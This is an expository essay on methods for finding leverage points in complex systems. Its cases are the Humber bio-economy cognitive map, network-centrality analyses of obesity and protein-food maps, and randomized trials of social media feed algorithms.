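People who worked in the Humber region of north-east England drew the map of its bio-based economy, whereas Forrester wrote World2's equations himself. Researchers led from the University of Surrey then searched the map for driver nodes and asked who in the region could influence those nodes.

The Humber is a tidal estuary with oil refineries, power stations, food factories and some of the busiest ports in Europe. In the early 2010s the region hoped to build a bio-based economy, which makes energy and chemicals from crops and organic waste instead of fossil fuels. It expected to produce half of Britain's biofuel within five years. The raw material, called feedstock, could come from nearby farms or through the ports.

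### Drawing and running the map

*Participatory Development and Analysis of a Fuzzy Cognitive Map* (Penn, Knight and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers made the map. They interviewed 18 people from local industry and politics, then held a one-day workshop. Eleven people from companies, local authorities and charities attended, though a later paper gives the number as 13. The participants agreed on 16 factors, including the price of fossil fuels, funding, infrastructure, jobs and community acceptance. They drew arrows between the factors and marked each arrow as positive or negative, and as weak, medium or strong. The published map has about 30 arrows.

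A map of this kind is a fuzzy cognitive map, which is roughly a causal loop diagram with a strength attached to each arrow. The strengths make it possible to run the map as a simple simulation. Penn and colleagues set weak, medium and strong arrows to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, with a minus sign for negative ones, and updated the factors in steps:

xₙ₊₁ = f(Axₙ)

Here x lists the values of the factors, A holds the strengths of the arrows, and f is a curve the modeller chooses. In the simplest version f changes nothing, so a factor's new value is the sum of the values of the factors that point to it, each multiplied by the strength of its arrow. A factor with no incoming arrows would drop to zero at once, so the researchers gave each such factor an arrow to itself of strength 1.

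Take three factors, with strengths made up for this example. The price of fossil fuels raises the competitiveness of bio-based products (0.7), and competitiveness raises bio-based energy production (0.7). Production slightly lowers competitiveness (−0.2), because it makes feedstock more expensive. If the current values are 1 for price, 0.5 for competitiveness and 0.5 for production, one update gives:

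- price: 1 × 1 = 1
- competitiveness: 0.7 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6
- production: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

After more updates, the values settle at 1, 0.61 and 0.43. They have no units, so the researchers used only their order, which they read as a ranking of importance.

The ranking depends heavily on f. Penn and colleagues also tried an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−0.05(x − 0.5))), and this time gave every factor an arrow to itself. In the three-factor example, price settles at 0.500, competitiveness at 0.503 and production at 0.504, which reverses the ranking. With these constants the curve is so flat that every factor ends up close to 0.5, and a factor's rank depends almost entirely on the total strength of the arrows pointing at it.

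In the Humber map, switching to the S-shaped curve moved finance from 13th place to 3rd. Some results, such as the top rank for bio-based energy production, did not change. But the choice of curve often mattered at least as much as the choice of map, and the participants had no way of knowing which curve was right. *A Web-based Tool for Identifying Strategic Intervention Points in Complex Systems* (Moschoyiannis, Elia and colleagues, 2016) gives this as the reason for abandoning the simulation and analysing only the map's connections.

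### Finding every control set

Three months after the workshop, the researchers showed the map to a group of local environmental managers, few of whom had helped to draw it. Nobody suggested removing an arrow, but people proposed many different additions and disagreed about land. The researchers therefore drew two new maps with 19 factors each, one in which the region imports its feedstock and another in which local farms grow it and compete with industry for land.

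Liu, Slotine and Barabási wanted to know the size of the smallest set of driver nodes, so their matching method needs to find only one such set. People choosing an intervention need to see the alternatives, so Moschoyiannis and colleagues wrote an algorithm that lists all the smallest sets, called control sets.

In a five-factor fragment of the Humber map, international instability affects both government policy and funding, because governments support home-grown energy when supplies from abroad look unsafe. Policy and funding each raise bio-based energy production, which creates jobs. A matching can pair instability with policy or with funding, but not with both, so the fragment has two control sets, instability with policy and instability with funding.

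The algorithm tests whether a factor can belong to a control set by deleting every arrow that points at it and recalculating the largest matching. Deleting the arrow into funding leaves the matching at three links, so funding belongs to at least one set, but deleting the arrows into energy production cuts it to two, so energy production belongs to none. The algorithm then finds the factors that belong to every set, and finally tries combinations of those that remain. The last step could take too long to be practical on a large map, but the Humber maps took less than a second, which is fast enough for a workshop.

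The map with imported feedstock has six control sets of six factors each, out of 27,132 possible groups of six. International instability, flood risk and the regulations that protect wildlife habitats belong to all six sets because, like the parameters in World2, they have no arrows pointing at them. The sets therefore differ only in their other three factors.

### Who can move what

The stakeholders rated each factor as easy, medium or hard to control, and the tool combined their average ratings into a score for each control set. The set that came out on top consists of:

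- habitat regulations
- international instability
- infrastructure
- flood risk
- the availability of land for feedstock
- knowledge

Average ratings conceal large differences between groups. Moschoyiannis and colleagues list five factors on which local authorities and industry disagreed.

| Factor | Rating by industry | Rating by local authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Medium | Easy |
| Flood risk | Hard | Medium |
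| Infrastructure | Medium | Hard |
| Land for feedstock | Medium | Hard |
| By-products | Easy | Hard |

If each of the five factors is left to the group that finds it easier, none is hard. Local authorities rated three of them as hard, and from their own ratings alone could reasonably have concluded that they had few options. Averaging the two groups' ratings would put by-products at medium, a rating that neither group gave. The table is arguably the most useful result of the exercise because it shows the two groups what they could do together, and drawing it up requires no control theory.

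Every control set includes international instability, which participants considered impossible to control, so by the method's own standard nobody in the Humber can control the map. The scores do not show this, because a factor that belongs to every set does not affect their order.

The participants wanted more bio-based energy and more jobs, not the power to set all 19 factors independently. In the five-factor fragment, someone who cares only about jobs can act on funding alone, since funding affects energy production, which affects jobs. They would have to respond to changes in international instability but not control it. A search for the smallest set of inputs that controls the chosen outcomes would have suited the stakeholders' aims better.

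The top set consists of areas for action rather than specific interventions. "Knowledge" might mean training courses, university research or advice to farmers. The set also doesn't show whether the region should tighten its habitat regulations or relax them. Meadows's list would at least rank the set's members, with regulations (rules) well above infrastructure (physical structure).

Knowledge and land for feedstock are both in the top control set, although the earlier simulations of the map with imported feedstock ranked them among the least important factors with either curve. The low rankings surprised Penn and colleagues, because land is controversial in the region and many people there consider training vital. The two results are compatible because the simulation ranks a factor by how high the other factors push it. A factor that little else affects tends to rank low and is also more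 likely to need its own input. Neither result measures how much a factor affects the others.

### One arrow more or less

A control set is only as reliable as the map it is based on, and this map records opinions. *Four analysis moments for fuzzy cognitive mapping in participatory research* notes that people and groups hold different views about causes, and that each view is partial and changes over time. Moschoyiannis and colleagues list their method's sensitivity to the map's structure as a limitation and leave the extent of that sensitivity for later research.

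Comparing their two maps gives some idea of it. In the map where local farms grow the feedstock, habitat regulations and flood risk affect the land available for it, as they already affected land for industry. With these extra arrows, land for feedstock no longer needs its own input and drops out of every control set. The region then has three control sets of five factors instead of six sets of six, so it needs fewer inputs but has fewer ways to choose them.

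Changing a single arrow in the five-factor fragment can have a similar effect.

| Change to the fragment | Control sets |
|---|---|
| None | Instability and policy; instability and funding |
| Add an arrow from policy to funding | Instability alone |
| Add an arrow from energy production to policy | Instability and policy; instability and funding; instability and jobs |
| Remove the arrow from instability to funding | Instability and funding |
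| Remove the arrow from energy production to jobs | Instability, jobs and policy; instability, jobs and funding |

Adding or removing one arrow can change the size of the sets by at most one, but it can greatly change which factors are in them. A workshop could easily draw or forget the arrow from policy to funding, since a government that favours an industry often subsidizes it. With this arrow, the fragment seems easier to control because it needs one input instead of two. But that input must go to international instability, the one factor that nobody in the region can influence, and funding, which someone might have been able to change, is no longer an option.

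The Humber maps probably lack at least one important arrow. Moschoyiannis and colleagues report that flood risk could be controlled indirectly, through infrastructure or land management. If so, an arrow should run from infrastructure to flood risk. Flood risk would then no longer belong to every control set, and it might not stay in the top set.

Arrows from a factor to itself matter even more. Moschoyiannis and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not apply to maps that contain them, but the simulation with the S-shaped curve gave every factor one. If the control analysis had kept these arrows, a single signal connected to several factors would have been enough, rather than six signals, for the reason Cowan and colleagues gave.

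A workshop could check for this weakness by adding and removing each doubtful arrow in turn and counting how often each factor still appears in a control set. Each calculation takes less than a second, so testing a hundred variants would be practical. The environmental managers had suggested many arrows that the researchers left out, and these would have been a good place to start.

### After the workshops

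Penn and colleagues write that participants found the mapping a useful way of thinking about the region. *Steering a Complex Adaptive System* (2015), a conference abstract about the project, describes the control analysis as a useful starting point for debating policy and for considering who can intervene and where. It also notes that the method does not show how to construct the inputs. These favourable accounts are the researchers' own impressions, and they do not separate the value of searching for control sets from the value of spending a day drawing a map and comparing ratings. That would require running workshops with and without the search.

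There is little sign that the control sets changed anything in the region. The University of Surrey's announcement, *Penn, Knight, Lloyd et al paper appears in PLoS ONE*, describes successful meetings with environmental managers and charities to develop a strategy, but it is referring to the mapping rather than the control sets. REF's *Modelling the evolution of a bio-based economy in the Humber region*, a case study for the national assessment of British university research, presents stakeholder engagement as a significant advantage of the approach. Neither the 2013 nor the 2016 paper reports a policy or investment that followed from the analysis.

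Other researchers have taken up parts of the method. Moschoyiannis and colleagues mention a doctoral thesis on managing upland peat, which used networks of more than 200 factors, and Schoenenberger and Tanase present their analysis of World2 as a continuation of the Humber work. Fuzzy cognitive maps are also still in use. For example, *Understanding system interdependencies in sustainable paper production from residue grass biomass* uses one to find drivers, barriers and feedback loops in a regional economy based on grass.

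Penn later helped write a guide to mapping workshops, CECAN's *Participatory Systems Mapping* (2020), which uses the Humber map as its example. The guide keeps the ratings, now on a scale from 0 to 3, but omits the search for control sets. It advises groups to look for factors they can control that have many outgoing arrows, which it calls potential levers. This is nearly the opposite of searching for driver nodes, which tend not to be the best-connected factors. A group can find potential levers on a whiteboard, and a forgotten arrow changes one factor's count by one instead of changing the whole list of options.

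## Maps of childhood obesity: looking for leverage points without equations

Like the Humber researchers, public health researchers often start with a map drawn by local people, without equations. Many rank the variables by centrality instead of looking for driver nodes. Centrality is a family of measures first used to find the most important people in a social network.

McGlashan, Johnstone and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying a Systems Map*, applied these measures to one community's causal loop diagram of childhood obesity. A working group of 12 people, including staff from local health services and government, developed the diagram over four workshops in 2014, and 49 people from the wider community attended the last one. The diagram has 114 variables and 209 arrows, about 1.6 percent of the arrows it could have. Getting from one variable to another takes 4.65 arrows on average, and the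 longest route, from the taste of the water to overeating, takes 16.

Researchers who rank variables in this way mostly use four measures:

- Degree is the number of arrows attached to a variable, and it splits into in-degree (incoming arrows) and out-degree (outgoing arrows).
- Closeness is high when a variable is, on average, only a few steps from the others.
- Betweenness measures how often a variable lies on the shortest route between two others.
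- Eigenvector centrality is high when a variable's neighbours are themselves well connected.

McGlashan and colleagues used degree and betweenness.

| Measure | Highest-ranked variables |
|---|---|
| In-degree | Level of physical activity (14), participation in sports (13), junk food consumption (11) |
| Out-degree | Advertising and sponsorship of fast food (7), schools with a healthy curriculum (6) |
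| Betweenness | Children with a healthy weight (805), participation in sports (791), positive body image (717), junk food consumption (638) |

The argument for betweenness is that change has to pass through these variables to spread. In this diagram, for example, an intervention on soft drinks would affect physical activity through healthy weight, body image and junk food. But the top variable, children with a healthy weight, is the outcome the community wants, so identifying it doesn't show how to achieve it. It probably ranks first because the participants drew the diagram to explain it.

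McGlashan and colleagues find it reassuring that well-known causes of obesity rank highest. This is weak support, because people who already know that inactivity and junk food matter will draw many arrows to them.

Their most practical suggestion comes from out-degree, the number of arrows leaving a variable. Several variables with high out-degree, such as fast-food advertising and single-parent families, have no incoming arrows, so the community may have no way to change them. By contrast, a healthy school curriculum affects six other variables, and the diagram shows that a school's canteen policy can change it. The guide that Penn helped write gives much the same advice.

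### What a high score is supposed to mean

In *Leverage analysis*, Murphy and Jones (2020) turned the centrality measures into advice for designers who work on social problems. They treat a variable with high betweenness as a bottleneck that could block a change, and variables with high eigenvector scores as potentially the true leverage points. They take high closeness to mean that a variable resists change and that changes to it do not spread easily. Other researchers take it to mean that the variable spreads its influence quickly, so the same score can lead to opposite advice.

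Murphy and Jones tried the measures on a diagram of teaching innovation in the schools of Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, which had 30 variables and 49 arrows. As in the obesity diagram, the variable with the highest eigenvector score was the subject of the map, in this case "innovation education", which they call the kernel of the model.

Murphy and Jones judged the other results by whether they made sense to people who knew the school system. Innovation lessons from outside the public schools came third on closeness, which was supposed to indicate resistance to change, even though such lessons are easy to start. They then widened the meaning of high closeness to "resilience or independence". On another measure, the low price of oil came third. They called this result "blatantly incorrect" and blamed the diagram, because the modeller had left out whatever drives oil prices. Both explanations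 are plausible, but if researchers can change the meaning of a score or blame the diagram whenever a result looks wrong, no result can count against the method.

They suggest a fairer test, in which experts name the main bottlenecks in a system and researchers compare their answers with the scores. That would show whether the scores agree with expert opinion, though not whether intervening on a high-scoring variable works.

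### The same system drawn five ways

In *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams* (2023), Crielaard, Quax and colleagues argue that these rankings lead to false inference. They found 29 papers that had used network analysis this way, 22 of them from 2021 or later. Several of the 29 papers based policy recommendations on the results.

They first tested whether betweenness and closeness give the same answer when the same system is drawn differently. Their starting diagram shows how a group's idea of a normal body mass index (BMI, weight divided by the square of height) affects eating and exercise, which in turn affect the norm. They redrew it in four ways, each of which a modeller could justify:

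- adding intermediate steps, such as daily energy intake
- adding the same steps along with age, height and weight
- merging eating and exercise into one variable
- deleting a variable that is only the difference between two others

The rankings differ between versions of the diagram. In the original, the group's norm ranks above individual BMI on betweenness, which suggests a community campaign for healthy diets. Adding the intermediate steps reverses that order, which suggests helping individuals change what they eat.

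The last and most telling change deletes the variable for the gap between a person's BMI and their ideal BMI. In the original, this gap drives both eating and exercise. In the shorter version, BMI and ideal BMI drive them directly, and both versions would give identical results in a simulation. But the routes from BMI to eating and exercise are one step shorter and no longer pass through the gap, so scores based on shortest routes can change even though the system has not. The number of driver nodes in World2 likewise depended on whether the analyst drew the auxiliaries.

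One measure, closeness, did better. When Crielaard and colleagues took the direction of the arrows into account and considered only variables that appear in all five versions, closeness ranked the same variable first in four versions. They suspect this was a coincidence.

They compared the rankings with each other, not with the results of simulated or real interventions. The test therefore shows that the rankings depend on arbitrary choices, but it doesn't show which ranking is wrong or whether larger diagrams have the same problem. Their conclusion that the practice is "at best premature and at worst incorrect" fits this evidence better than the unqualified claim of false inference in their title.

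### What the measures leave out

The rest of the case is theoretical. Crielaard and colleagues identify six conflicts between the assumptions behind the measures and what a causal loop diagram represents.

Some studies ignore the direction of the arrows. Wu and Wang (2025), in *Simulated Intervention on Cross-Sectional Nested Data*, show why this matters with two small networks of psychological symptoms. In one, symptom A influences four others, and in the other, those four influence A. If direction is ignored, A has the same centrality in both networks, but treating A would relieve the other symptoms only in the first.

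Betweenness and closeness also assume that whatever moves through a network takes the shortest route. This is reasonable for parcels, but a change in a causal diagram spreads along every route at once and can return to where it started. In the obesity diagram, positive body image encourages sport, sport helps children reach a healthy weight, and a healthy weight improves body image. Suppose half of any improvement in body image returns after one trip round this loop. The total improvement is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., or twice the original, a doubling that the shortest-route measures do not include.

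Researchers who use these measures assume that influence weakens with every step, so a variable with short routes to the others should matter most. This is partly right. For example, the energy needed to control Pasqualetti and colleagues' chain grows quickly with its length. But a distant variable that feeds a strong reinforcing loop can easily matter more than a nearby one that does not.

Three of the other conflicts concern the variables themselves:

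- The measures treat all variables as the same kind of thing, although a change in national policy may have a larger or faster effect than a change in one person's habits.
- Variables can overlap, as when a diagram includes both the global food environment and the special offers in a local supermarket.
- Each variable gets its score in isolation, so the scores cannot show whether two interventions would reinforce each other or cancel out.

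Crielaard and colleagues also note that the effect of one variable may depend on another. Fewer cars may lead to more cycling, but only where the streets are suitable. Attaching a fixed strength to each arrow would not capture this, because the strength would have to change with the streets.

They add that most of Meadows's stronger leverage points, such as feedback loops, rules, goals and paradigms, are not single variables. A ranking of variables cannot identify them directly, however good the measure is.

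The remaining conflict is over the signs of the arrows, which the centrality measures ignore. Crielaard and colleagues give the example of a variable that raises two others when the planner wants to raise only one, so the planner can't get the wanted effect without the unwanted one. A similar problem can arise with a single outcome.

### When the most central variable does nothing

Suppose a town wants to reduce excess weight among its children. Its map has seven variables:

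- Club fees reduce participation in sport, and transport to the club increases it.
- Sport leads to more exercise (0.5), but also to more junk food from the club canteen (0.5).
- Exercise reduces excess weight (−0.6), and junk food increases it (0.6).
- A healthier canteen menu reduces junk food (−0.4).

The numbers, invented for this example, give the change in one variable for each unit of change in the other, once everything has settled.

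| Variable | Degree | Betweenness | Effect of one more unit on excess weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation in sport | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Junk food | 3 | 2.5 | +0.6 |
| Exercise | 2 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| Club fees | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Transport to the club | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthier canteen menu | 1 | 0 | −0.24 |

Sport is the most central variable by a wide margin. Every route from fees or transport to exercise, junk food or weight passes through it, which gives it a betweenness of 6. But an extra unit of sport reduces excess weight by 0.30 through exercise (0.5 × 0.6) and increases it by 0.30 through junk food, so the net effect is zero. Changing the canteen menu does reduce excess weight, although the menu has only one arrow and a betweenness of zero.

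Sport may still be worth encouraging for other reasons. The two paths cancel out in this example only because they are equally strong, and if the canteen sold less junk food, sport would reduce weight. A careful reader could tell from the signs on the map that the two paths work against each other, but not which is stronger. Degree and betweenness do not show either of these things.

Software can introduce further errors. Crielaard and colleagues point out that the closeness function in NetworkX, a widely used Python package, measures how easily the other variables reach a given variable. An analyst looking for a variable that easily reaches the others has to adapt the function. Otherwise, it would rank excess weight, the outcome, first on the town's map.

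### Simulating without data

The usual alternative is to turn the diagram into equations and simulate interventions, but this requires data and expertise that many communities do not have. *Diagrams-to-Dynamics (D2D)*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a way to do this without data. The user labels each variable as a stock, a flow or auxiliary, or a constant. The method combines these labels with the diagram's existing arrows and signs to build an exploratory model, then simulates interventions and reports how uncertain the results are.

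The town's map can illustrate the principle, though the method was not tested on it. Excess weight is a stock. Sport, exercise and junk food are auxiliaries, and fees, transport and the menu are constants. Suppose nobody knows how strong any arrow is, so each strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, while the signs stay as drawn. An analyst picks a random strength for every arrow, calculates the effect of one more unit of sport and of one more unit of healthier menu, and repeats this many times.

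A healthier menu reduces excess weight in every draw, while sport reduces it in half of the draws and increases it in the other half. Sport reduces excess weight by more than the menu does in only 29 percent of draws. These results are much more useful than a centrality score because they show in which direction to change a factor and how far to trust the ranking.

It also shows that the uncertainty about sport depends heavily on how much junk food children buy when they go to the club, which the town could find out next with a survey.

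| Strength of the arrow from sport to junk food | Draws in which sport reduces weight | Draws in which sport reduces weight more than the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 50 percent | 29 percent |
| Anything from 0 to 0.2 | 82 percent | 44 percent |
| Exactly 0 | 100 percent | 50 percent |

Even if sport doesn't lead to any junk food, the two interventions rank equally, so the town would have to choose between them on cost or measure the other arrows on the map.

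The results also depend on the range of strengths the analyst allows, and the range from 0 to 1 is as arbitrary as the values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 in the Humber simulation. But random draws show how much the results depend on the guesses, while a single set of guesses gives one ranking that looks certain. The simulation also treats one unit of sport as equal to one unit of menu, although one may cost far more than the other.

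*Diagrams-to-Dynamics (D2D)* reports that the method helps to separate strong candidates from weak ones. The method's results were closer to those of a model fitted to data than the results of centrality analysis were. The test with five versions lacked this kind of evidence, which compares a ranking with simulated interventions. But the comparison involved only one fitted model, and both models used the same diagram and labels. It therefore shows how well the method works without data but not whether the diagram is right, because both models would be wrong in the same way if the people who drew it had left out an important arrow.

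Psychologists have developed a similar approach. Wu and Wang describe an algorithm that raises or lowers each symptom's baseline probability in a simulation, records how the other symptoms respond, and picks the symptom whose change has the largest total effect. They extend it to data from several groups so that it can find different targets for different regions.

### Seventeen maps of protein foods

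Researchers have continued to rank variables by centrality. *Mapping determinants of alternative protein food intake across 13 European countries* (Zaleskiewicz, Kulis and colleagues, 2026) examines what leads people to eat foods made from plant protein, insects, fungi and similar sources. In late 2023, 166 people from across the food system, including producers, nutritionists and consumers, drew 17 maps in separate workshops, five of them in Poland. Each map has between 10 and 34 variables. The researchers chose leverage points mainly by eigenvector score and then looked for recurring themes.

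| Theme | Maps in which it was a leverage point |
|---|---|
| Consumers' knowledge and education | 8 |
| Social norms and encouragement | 7 |
| Advertising, promotion and influencers | 7 |
| Beliefs and rules about health and safety | 5 |

The workshops left the amount of alternative protein people eat off every map, on the assumption that everything else affects it. A variable could therefore score highly because it had many connections to other causes, even if it hardly affected what people eat. The maps contain no arrows to diets, so they cannot show whether education or advertising would change diets more.

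Another problem with the eigenvector scores is that the software most likely ignored the direction of the arrows. Murphy and Jones, citing a textbook by Mark Newman, explain that when arrows have a direction, only variables in a feedback loop, or downstream of one, can score above zero. The maps from the Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Portugal and Slovenia have no feedback loops, so every score on them should be zero. But the published scores are as high as 0.58 for fear of the unknown in the Czech Republic and 0.51 for cultural habits in France.

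Zaleskiewicz and colleagues cite the criticism by Crielaard and colleagues and acknowledge that eigenvector scores give no insight into more complex associations. They say that their separate analysis of feedback loops partly makes up for this. But that analysis can only help with maps that have loops, and for maps with 50 or more loops, they used centrality to choose which to keep.

They are rightly cautious about differences between countries. Three of the Polish workshops were made up mostly of clinical nutritionists, yet produced quite different leverage points. The themes that recur across maps are better evidence of what people in the food system believe, which may be useful to anyone who needs their support. But all participants received a list of possible influences on consumers two weeks before the workshop, which may explain some of the agreement.

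Another 2026 conference abstract, *Screening potential leverage points in complex systems using an analytical framework*, makes a more modest claim for centrality. It proposes combining a form of eigenvector centrality with scores for how much each variable influences the others and depends on them, then checking the top candidates against the diagram's feedback loops. This produces hypotheses to test by simulation but doesn't prove that a leverage point exists. McGlashan and colleagues similarly proposed simulating changes to the most central variables in 2016.

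Screening variables with a quick calculation makes sense if the diagram is too large to simulate every intervention, but it may discard the best target. On the town's map, keeping only the three variables with the highest degree or betweenness would keep sport and drop the canteen menu, which would then never be simulated. Simulating a few randomly chosen low-ranked variables as well would show how often the screen discards the best target.

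### Driver nodes on the same map

Structural controllability avoids some of these objections, although it still ignores the sign and strength of every arrow. It uses the direction of the arrows, does not assume that influence takes the shortest route, and identifies a set of inputs that work together instead of scoring each variable in isolation.

On the town's map, the largest matching leaves club fees, transport and the canteen menu unmatched, so these three are the driver nodes and sport is not. They are selected only because no arrow points to them. Fees and transport cannot affect weight, since they act only through sport, yet control centrality gives fees a higher score than the menu, 4 against 3, because fees are at the start of a longer chain.

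The score of 4 assumes that the paths through exercise and junk food do not cancel exactly. They stop cancelling if the arrow from sport to junk food has a strength of 0.495 instead of 0.5, but reducing excess weight by one unit would still take about 333 units of extra sport, compared with about four units of healthier menu. Control is then possible in theory but useless in practice, as with the tubs that drain at 10 and 11 percent.

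Redrawing the BMI diagram can also make the system look easier to control than it is. With the gap included, the five variables (BMI, ideal BMI, gap, eating and exercise) need three drivers, which are BMI, the ideal, and either eating or exercise. If the modeller deletes the gap and draws arrows from BMI and the ideal straight to eating and exercise, the matching method gives only two drivers, BMI and the ideal.

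The second answer is wrong for this system. Eating and exercise still both respond to the difference between BMI and the ideal. If they have no dynamics of their own, they move in fixed proportion, and nobody can set them separately through BMI and the ideal. The method misses this because the equations tie the strengths of the four new arrows together.

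## Social media feeds run by algorithms

On most large social media platforms, an algorithm decides which posts each person sees. Researchers have changed these algorithms in randomized trials with thousands of users, arguably at several levels of Meadows's list. Control theorists have also written equations for the same system.

### From posts to ranking and back

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that X, formerly Twitter, has about 42 million daily users. They write roughly 400 million posts a day, and each reads a few hundred. The platform therefore has to pick about one post in a million for each reader. It removes illegal posts, gathers candidate posts, ranks them and mixes in advertisements.

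Platforms mostly rank posts by how likely the reader is to engage with them. In April 2023, for instance, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. A much simplified version with two kinds would be

score = P(like) + w × P(reply)

where P is a predicted probability and w is the weight that engineers give to replies. Suppose a reader has a 10 percent chance of liking a picture of a friend's dog and a 1 percent chance of replying to it. For an angry political post, the chances are 4 and 5 percent. The dog comes first if w is below 1.5, and the angry post comes first if w is above it.

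The ranking is part of several reinforcing loops. More people see a post near the top, so it collects more likes and reposts, which can push it higher. People also follow accounts that the feed shows them, and those accounts' later posts become candidates for the feed. More slowly, people who write posts learn what gets attention and write more of it. Readers' limited time restrains these loops, because every post that moves up pushes another down.

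Different people can intervene at different points:

- Engineers choose which kinds of engagement count, how much each one counts and where candidates come from.
- Users choose whom to follow and, on some platforms, whether to see a ranked or a chronological feed.
- Legislators can require platforms to offer particular options.
- Researchers can reorder posts with a browser extension, even if the platform does not cooperate.

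### What people click and what they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023 they collected the top ten tweets from each feed for 806 American users, then asked each user about every tweet in random order.

The engagement ranking selected more partisan tweets and more tweets hostile to the reader's political opponents. Both differences were 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread in the answers). Among political tweets, the largest difference was in anger, at 0.75 standard deviations. Readers also felt worse about their opponents after reading the tweets the algorithm picked.

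Users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the political tweets in the chronological feed. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines the feeds of 715 American users and also traces the mismatch between feeds and users' values to engagement itself.

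One possible remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated and keeping the ten that the user most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. It had about the same amount of hostility towards the other side as the engagement feed, and about the same effect on how readers felt about their opponents.

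When several tweets had the same rating, Milli and colleagues also tried choosing the less hostile ones. This small change to the objective greatly reduced hostility without giving people more tweets from their own side. The result came from a simulation with 20 tweets to choose from. Nobody used either feed in daily life, so the study can't show how readers or writers would have adapted.

### Switching the algorithm off and on

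During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though Facebook users saw less uncivil language. In the three months after the switch, neither their political attitudes nor their dislike of people who support the other party (affective polarization) measurably changed.

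A related trial during the same election reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. These users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language. However, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes studied, including affective polarization.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that feed algorithms can have political effects. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before the trial, 76 percent had used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one, so the trial tested both switching the algorithm off and switching it on.

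| Outcome, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

People who switched the algorithm on became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, but those who switched it off did not become less conservative.

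One explanation from system dynamics is that the accounts a person follows are a stock, and the algorithm adds to it. Switching the algorithm off stops the inflow but leaves the accounts already followed in place. Gauthier and colleagues found evidence for this. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who spent the trial on the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

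The explanation is uncertain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also have differed in ways that nobody measured. The estimates for switching on the algorithmic feed are also less precise, because only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed.

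The effect of a chronological feed on engagement may also vary over time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to a chronological feed using records of who had retweeted whom, and finds that the switch raises engagement in about a third of the months.

### A right to an unprofiled feed

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system, including the feed, that does not use profiling. Profiling means making automated predictions about a person from data about them. The first large platforms have had to comply since August 2023.

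The law does not require the alternative to the profiled feed to be chronological. Meta offered chronological feeds of followed accounts, while TikTok offered videos that were popular locally and worldwide. The profiled feed can remain the default, so the law's effect depends on how many people find the alternative and keep using it. In October 2025, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, a court in Amsterdam ordered the company to make the choice easier to find and to stop its apps from reverting to the profiled feed.

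The American trial on X gives some idea of how many people choose a different feed when it is easy to find. X showed the two feeds as adjacent tabs, and about a quarter of participants were using the chronological one before the trial. But the participants were active American users who had joined a survey panel, so the share of people in the EU who use their legal option could be very different.

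The results of the trial also suggest that the option will do little to change the opinions of people who have used a ranked feed for years. It may matter more for new users, who haven't yet followed the accounts that the algorithm would recommend. If legislators wanted to change what people believe, they might therefore do better to regulate the feed that people get when they join than a setting they can change later. The right to refuse profiling may still be worth having, even if it doesn't change anyone's political opinions.

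### Reranking posts by their content

A chronological feed stops ranking posts by engagement but does not select for anything better. Large language models made a more precise change possible because they can assess the content of posts quickly enough to reorder a feed as it loads.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rerank participants' feeds on X. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and flagged posts with at least four. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people took part for ten days, with the reranking active for the last seven. One experiment moved flagged posts far down the feed, and a parallel experiment added more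 of them.

Participants rated the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. In surveys within the feed, participants also reported less anger and sadness when flagged posts were rarer, though this difference had disappeared by the end of the trial. Participants did not significantly change how much they used X or how often they reposted.

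The first experiment reduced exposure to flagged posts by 91 percent and the second increased it by 23 percent, yet the two effects were about the same size. Each added post therefore seems to have had several times the effect of each removed one, perhaps because the added posts all agreed with the reader's politics. The margins of error are also wide, since the true effect of seeing fewer flagged posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

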